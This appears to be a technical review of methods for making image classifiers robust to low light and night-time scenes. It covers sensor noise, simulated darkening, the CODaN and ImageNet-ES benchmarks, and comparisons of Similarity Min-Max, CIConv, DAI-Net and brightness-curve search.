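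In a camera, the sensor turns light into an electrical signal, and software then reduces noise, corrects colours and produces the final image (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*). The software can't recover detail that the sensor didn't record. Darkening a finished daylight photograph changes only the final image, so it keeps the detail that the sensor recorded in daylight.

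Shot noise occurs because photons arrive at random moments, so two identical exposures of a grey wall collect slightly different numbers of them. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N, which is 1 per cent of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10 per cent for 100. The sensor's electronics add read noise, which is about the same size at any light level and so matters mainly in the dark.

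Rounding to 256 levels also distorts dark pictures more than bright ones, and it can shift colours. A nearly neutral pixel at levels (2.6, 2.4, 2.4) becomes (3, 2, 2) in the file, which raises its HSV saturation from 0.08 to 0.33. Brightening the picture later makes the false red visible.

Night scenes also have different light sources from day scenes. A street lamp has its own colour and lights only part of the scene, so two walls that look equally bright by day can differ greatly in brightness at night. The camera compensates for the lack of light, but a longer exposure adds motion blur, a wider aperture reduces depth of field, and a higher ISO, the sensor's sensitivity setting, may add visible noise. A photograph taken in the dark can therefore look bright and still be hard to classify.

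A global change gives pixels with equal values in a channel equal new values. Even an exhaustive search over brightness, contrast and gamma therefore cannot make a flat grey wall grainy or light half of it with a lamp.

### Simulating the camera

In *Towards Robust Low Light Image Enhancement*, Aghajanzadeh and Forsyth (2022) start from ordinary photographs and simulate the missing stages to train a network that brightens dark pictures.

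1. Multiply the picture by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. Undo a camera's response curve, the function that turns light into pixel values, so that the numbers are proportional to light.
3. Multiply them by a random weight between 0.01 and 0.09.
4. Add random shot and read noise.
5. Apply a camera response curve again to get pixel values.

Their introduction describes scaling the picture before adding noise, but their written algorithm adds the noise first. Scaling a noisy picture shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the darkened picture has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the daylight one.

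The table shows the simulation for three grey pixels. The simulation assumes that a white pixel collects 10,000 photons in daylight, that read noise is equivalent to 5 photons, and that the response curve is the common approximation light^(1/2.2). The evening scene has 5 per cent as much light. The last row shows gamma 3, which darkens the medium pixel about as much as the evening light does.

| | Bright pixel | Medium pixel | Dark pixel |
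|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value by day | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Photons by day | 6,121 | 2,176 | 290 |
| Noise by day, relative to signal | 1.3% | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Photons in the evening | 306 | 109 | 14 |
| Noise in the evening, relative to signal | 5.9% | 10.6% | 43% |
| Pixel value in the evening, before noise | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Pixel value after gamma 3 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Darkening an image with gamma leaves bright pixels much too bright and dark pixels almost black, and it adds no noise. If pixel values are proportional to light^(1/2.2), losing 95 per cent of the light multiplies every value by 0.26, because (a · light)^(1/2.2) = a^(1/2.2) · light^(1/2.2). Multiplicative brightness is therefore a better model than gamma of a uniform drop in light, at least before noise and rounding.

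By the same formula, Aghajanzadeh and Forsyth's weights of 0.01 to 0.09 correspond to brightness factors of about 0.12 to 0.33. Random colour jitter at strength 0.4 goes no lower than a factor of 0.6, which corresponds to a third of the daylight, so a worst-case search within jitter's range would never train the model on a night-time exposure.

Digital tests also often don't darken pictures enough. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied the RGB values of 50,000 ImageNet pictures by factors from 0.5 to 2.9. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 85.8 per cent accuracy on the originals to 80.0 at a factor of 0.5, and to 53.9 at 2.9. Halving pixel values lowered accuracy by only about 6 points, but it corresponds to 22 per cent of the light, which is still much brighter than night. The 85.8 per cent is about 10 points above a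 ResNet-50's usual score, so the pictures may come from the network's own training set. Training with AugMix raised accuracy on the altered pictures, though the paper shows this only in a plot.

It is less clear whether a classifier needs the noise in training. When Aghajanzadeh and Forsyth left noise out of the simulation, their brightener improved on one test set of 15 pictures and got worse on two larger sets. Those tests measure how closely a brightened picture matches a well-lit one, not how well a classifier recognises what is in it.

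### The CODaN test

*Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021) introduced CODaN (Common Objects Day and Night), a dataset that directly tests day-to-night recognition. It contains photographs of ten common kinds of object, drawn from ImageNet, COCO and ExDark. A classifier trains on 1,000 daytime pictures per class and then takes separate day and night tests. "Zero-shot" means that the classifier is given no night photographs before the test.

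Lengyel and colleagues' baseline, a ResNet-18, scored 80.4 per cent by day and 48.3 per cent at night, a gap of 32 points, even though it was trained with random jitter in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. They didn't train a network without jitter, so we can't tell from this result how much the jitter helped. The two tests also use different photographs, so some of the gap may come from the objects or the framing.

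Lengyel and colleagues describe 3,000 pictures for each test, but later papers use 2,500. At an accuracy of 55 per cent on 2,500 pictures, the choice of pictures alone gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Methods tested on the same pictures share much of that error, but a gap of 1 or 2 points between them still needs caution.

### Similarity Min-Max

The closest test of the worst-case idea on real night photographs is by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity Min-Max*. They train a network D to darken daytime pictures in a way that changes the classifier's features as much as possible, and then train the classifier to keep its features the same. If F is the part of the classifier that computes features and I is a daytime picture, the objective is

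max over F, min over D of Sim(F(I), F(D(I))),

where Sim measures the similarity of two lists of features. Without further limits, D could paint everything black and F could return the same features for every picture. Both would satisfy the objective and teach nothing, so Luo and colleagues constrain both networks.

The darkening applies a curve, h(x) = αx² + (1 − α)x, eight times. D predicts the strength α, between 0 and 1, separately for every colour value of every pixel. If α were 0.2 in each round, the curve would turn 0.8 into 0.46, 0.5 into 0.16 and 0.2 into 0.04. Like gamma, it darkens shadows most in proportion and leaves white unchanged. Since white areas rarely stay white in night photographs, D also predicts a second set of values that rescale each pixel around the curve, so that white can darken too.

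Training has two stages.

1. Keep a daytime-trained classifier fixed and train D. For each picture, the program draws a target brightness between 0 and 0.5. D must match that brightness, keep the colours plausible and vary α smoothly except at the edges of objects. Within these limits, it learns to make the features as different as possible.
2. Keep D fixed and train the classifier. The target brightness now lies between 0 and 0.2, with random variation between pixels and between patches. The classifier learns the correct labels for the original and the darkened picture, while a second loss pulls their features together.

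Luo and colleagues compare the first stage to adversarial training because D produces the worst cases in terms of feature similarity. Unlike a search over three global parameters, D can darken one object more than the next. The overall darkness is drawn at random, so D chooses only how to distribute it over the picture, and it searches against the frozen daytime classifier. Worst-case photometric training would also choose the overall darkness, and it would repeat the search against the current classifier after every update.

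Luo and colleagues also tried training D and the classifier in alternation, which is closer to ordinary worst-case training. Accuracy on night images was 63.8 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent when they trained the two in separate stages. They attribute the drop to difficulty balancing the two networks.

### What the learned darkening adds

The next table compares the full method with simpler versions on CODaN's night test. The two versions with fixed darkening keep the second training stage unchanged and use a single strength, which Luo and colleagues chose after several trials.

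| Training | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, daytime pictures only | 53.32% |
| Fixed brightness factor | 57.96% |
| Fixed gamma | 63.96% |
| Learned darkening with a gamma curve | 64.16% |
| Learned darkening, neither similarity loss | 64.08% |
| Learned darkening, no search for dissimilar features | 64.56% |
| Learned darkening, features not pulled together | 64.88% |
| Full method | 65.87% |

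A fixed gamma provides 10.6 points of the full method's 12.6-point gain. Searching for dissimilar features adds 1.3 points (from 64.56 to 65.87). Most of the benefit therefore comes simply from training on dark copies, which fits the earlier evidence that coverage matters more than the search.

Luo and colleagues report the best score after several trials. If they judged those trials on the night test, the fixed strengths have a small unfair advantage. But a single fixed gamma is also a weak form of random augmentation. No method in the table used a random range of gammas or the worst of several, so the experiment doesn't show which of those would do better.

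Fixed gamma beats a fixed brightness factor by 6 points, although multiplication better models an evenly dimmer scene. A likely reason is that lamps, windows and lit faces stay bright at night while their surroundings go nearly black, and gamma produces a similar spread of values. Luo and colleagues note that real night pictures contain artificial lights, which are very hard to simulate accurately without night data.

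Similarity Min-Max also compares its method with three other approaches. Enhancement methods brighten the night picture and pass it to the unchanged daytime classifier. Domain generalisation trains the classifier for unfamiliar data in general, without using the fact that the test pictures will be dark. The third approach, like Similarity Min-Max, prepares the classifier for darkness without using night pictures.

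| Approach | Method | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-18 | 53.32% |
| Enhancement | EnlightenGAN | 56.68% |
| Enhancement | Zero-DCE++ | 57.96% |
| Enhancement | URetinexNet | 58.72% |
| Domain generalisation | MixStyle | 53.12% |
| Domain generalisation | IRM | 54.52% |
| Preparation for darkness | MAET | 56.48% |
| Preparation for darkness | CIConv | 60.32% |
| Preparation for darkness | Similarity Min-Max | 65.87% |

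MAET makes dark training pictures by simulating the camera's processing. This is a more physical simulation than the fixed gamma, but its recognition score is 7.5 points lower. Luo and colleagues blame its sensor-specific settings and, in tests on street scenes, too much added noise. The gamma version also had the second stage's feature loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the darkening method.

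Similarity Min-Max also helped on other night-time tasks. One was semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. The method raised mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, from 34.3 to 44.9 on one data set and from 30.6 to 40.2 on another. All six enhancement methods tested lowered this score on both data sets, probably because they handle scenes with many lamps badly.

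### Building in resistance to lighting

To prepare a network for night without training it on dark pictures, Lengyel and colleagues replaced its first layer with CIConv, which detects edges in a way that changes in lighting should not affect. Their best version, W, divides the strength of each edge by the local brightness. An edge between brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.8 has a difference of 0.4 and a mean of 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.67. At a tenth of the brightness, the difference is 0.04 and the mean is 0.06, so the ratio stays the same under uniform dimming.

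Dividing by the mean amplifies noise in the dark, because a small random difference divided by a tiny mean gives a large ratio. CIConv therefore blurs the picture slightly first and learns how much blur works best. More blur suppresses noise but removes detail.

W raised accuracy at night from 48.3 to 59.7 per cent, and daytime accuracy from 80.4 to 81.5. Other versions, which also ignored shading, reflections or the colour of the light, scored 50 to 53 per cent at night. Ignoring more of the lighting also discards information that helps to identify objects. W's 11-point gain at night came on top of random jitter, so this design can still help a network trained with ordinary photometric augmentation.

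*Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation* (Du, Shi and Deng, 2023) uses Retinex theory, which treats a picture as reflectance times illumination. Reflectance is a property of the objects, so it should be the same by day and night. The paper's method, DAI-Net, trains on pairs of a well-lit picture and a simulated dark copy. An added branch learns to predict reflectance from the network's early features, and further losses train the network to produce matching features and reflectances for the two pictures. The branch is used only in training, so it adds no time when the network runs.

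DAI-Net reached 68.4 per cent on CODaN, 2.6 points above Similarity Min-Max. Du and colleagues also tested it on finding faces in dark street photographs, using mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 100. In their ablation, the results depended heavily on how the network used simulated dark pictures.

| Training | mAP on dark photographs |
|---|---|
| Well-lit pictures only | 15.2 |
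| Simulated dark pictures | 11.6 |
| Pairs, with reflectance prediction | 20.5 |
| Also with repeated decomposition into reflectance and illumination | 22.3 |
| Also with matching early features | 23.5 |

Training directly on simulated dark pictures made the detector worse, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the simulation differs from real darkness. Such pictures helped when the network had to find what they shared with the well-lit originals. In another experiment, a detector trained on simulated dark pictures and then on labelled photographs taken in real darkness scored 54.0, against 48.3 for one that started with well-lit pictures.

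This pattern matters for worst-case photometric training with the plain min-max objective, which trains only on the altered picture. In Du and colleagues' tests, linking the two versions improved results more than the dark pictures themselves did. But Luo and colleagues' classifier gained nearly 11 points from labelled dark copies without any similarity loss, so the benefit of such a link depends on the task and how the pictures are darkened.

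### Where the scores stood in 2025

The most recent comparison on CODaN seems to be *From Enhancement to Understanding* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025), which adapted a generative image model to brighten night photographs without changing the classifier. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 60.9 per cent, higher than any of the 19 other enhancement results in its table. That is 5 points below Similarity Min-Max and 7.5 below DAI-Net, but both methods retrain the classifier, and their results come from other papers.

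Scores for enhancement methods vary between papers. Luo and colleagues report 58.4 per cent for the RUAS method, while Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 51.6 per cent, which is lower than the classifier scores without enhancement. Two older methods score about 14 per cent in the 2025 table, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A processing error seems more likely than the methods failing that badly.

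Pictures that look better are not always easier to classify. The method LightenDiffusion matched well-lit reference photographs most closely on one standard test of picture quality, but reached only 57.4 per cent accuracy on CODaN. This is a reason to judge low-light methods directly on recognition.

*QRetinex-Net* (2025) also takes the Retinex approach. It keeps DAI-Net's detector but replaces the network that separates reflectance from illumination with one that handles red, green and blue together.

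*Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) compares training on daytime photographs, on night photographs and on both. With daytime photographs alone, detection collapsed at night and classification got worse for all three networks tested. Adding real night photographs improved results even after controlling for the amount of training data. Where labelled night photographs are available, training on them is the benchmark for synthetic darkening.

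### Searching for a damaging brightness curve

*Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) directly compares searched and random brightness changes on a different task. Its networks estimate the colour of the light in a photograph so that software can remove a yellow or blue cast. The error is the angle, in degrees, between the estimated and true colours of the light, each treated as a direction in RGB space.

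The colour of a lamp doesn't depend on its strength, so brightness should hardly affect a network's estimate of that colour. Xie and colleagues tested this with 800 computer-generated pictures of 20 scenes. The training and test pictures had the same scenes and light colours, but the lamps were in different positions. Six networks had mean errors of 0.1 to 0.8 degrees on the training pictures and 0.8 to 3.0 degrees on the test pictures. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to brightness, but moving a lamp also moves the shadows, and networks generally make fewer errors on the pictures they trained on.

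Their remedy, BRE, alters brightness through one global curve with 32 straight segments, each with its own slope. It keeps the ratios of red, green and blue in each pixel the same. BRE runs on each training batch.

1. Start from the curve that changes nothing.
2. Compute the derivative of the error with respect to the 32 slopes.
3. Take one step in the direction that increases the error. The step length follows a running average of the size of recent derivatives, so a network that is more sensitive to brightness gets larger changes.
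4. Blend the altered picture with the original in a random proportion.
5. Train on the result, with an added loss that pulls the features of the two versions together.

In the ablation, Xie and colleagues replaced the searched curve with a random brightness change. The table gives the mean and median error of one network, C4, on two sets of real photographs.

| Training | ColorChecker, mean | ColorChecker, median | Cube+, mean | Cube+, median |
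|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.58° | 1.09° | 1.40° | 0.97° |
| Random brightness change | 1.58° | 1.13° | 1.40° | 0.99° |
| Searched curve, no feature loss | 1.54° | 1.07° | 1.35° | 0.93° |
| Searched curve (full BRE) | 1.52° | 1.05° | 1.31° | 0.89° |

Random changes gave no improvement, while the curve found by search lowered the mean error by 4 per cent on one data set and 6 per cent on the other. This is the best evidence so far that, on ordinary photographs, searching for a damaging global photometric change can work better than choosing one at random. Sehwag and colleagues, by contrast, found that worst-of-10 and a single random draw gave similar accuracy.

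The number of parameters may explain the difference. A random direction among 32 slopes typically has about 18 per cent (1/√32) of its length along the most damaging direction, compared with 58 per cent among three parameters. Random draws therefore miss damaging curves more often than damaging brightness, contrast or gamma settings. A classifier also has to ignore the light that this network measures, so the same curve could affect it much less.

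The evidence is also thin. The gains of 0.06 and 0.09 degrees come from one network and one random seed, and Xie and colleagues do not report the range of the random changes. If that range was too wide or too narrow, random training would look worse than it is. They found that the best fixed step length for the search varied from 0.05 to 0.15 between networks and data sets, so strength matters. Neither set of photographs was designed to test low light.

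### Real cameras with controlled exposure

CODaN's day and night pictures show different objects, which makes it hard to separate the effect of light from everything else. To avoid this, Baek and colleagues showed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with two ceiling lamps on and then off. Their data set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

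The test set uses 1,000 of the pictures. For each state of the lamps, the camera took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, covering every combination of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The brightest combination gives a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest. This range is far wider than an image file can hold, so some photographs lose nearly all of their content.

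These settings separate brightness from noise, which digital darkening cannot do. At the same aperture, a 1/4-second exposure at ISO 250 gives a picture about four times as bright as a 1/1000-second exposure at ISO 16,000. But the first collects 250 times as much light, so its shot noise is about 16 times smaller relative to the signal. Matching the brightness of the two files would not remove that difference.

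Baek and colleagues found that existing digital augmentations do not cover the shifts in ImageNet-ES. Adding camera and lighting variations to those augmentations improved robustness on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. They did not study worst-case photometric training, but their result suggests that training on brightness, contrast and gamma changes, however wide the range, does not fully prepare a classifier for real exposure changes.

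ImageNet-ES mainly tests exposure, because it photographs images on a screen, which stays bright when the lamps are off. A follow-up, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, photographs printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, so the subject itself gets darker in dim light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the follow-up's test set as 192,000 photographs, three times as many as in the original.

Changing the camera settings can also partly replace training. Baek and colleagues report that, with well-chosen settings, the compact network EfficientNet performed comparably to much larger transformer models. Automatic exposure aims for pictures that look good to people, but the best settings for the classifier were not always the ones people prefer. A camera used only for classification could therefore set its exposure differently and collect more light, reducing the need for augmentation to compensate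 for dark images.
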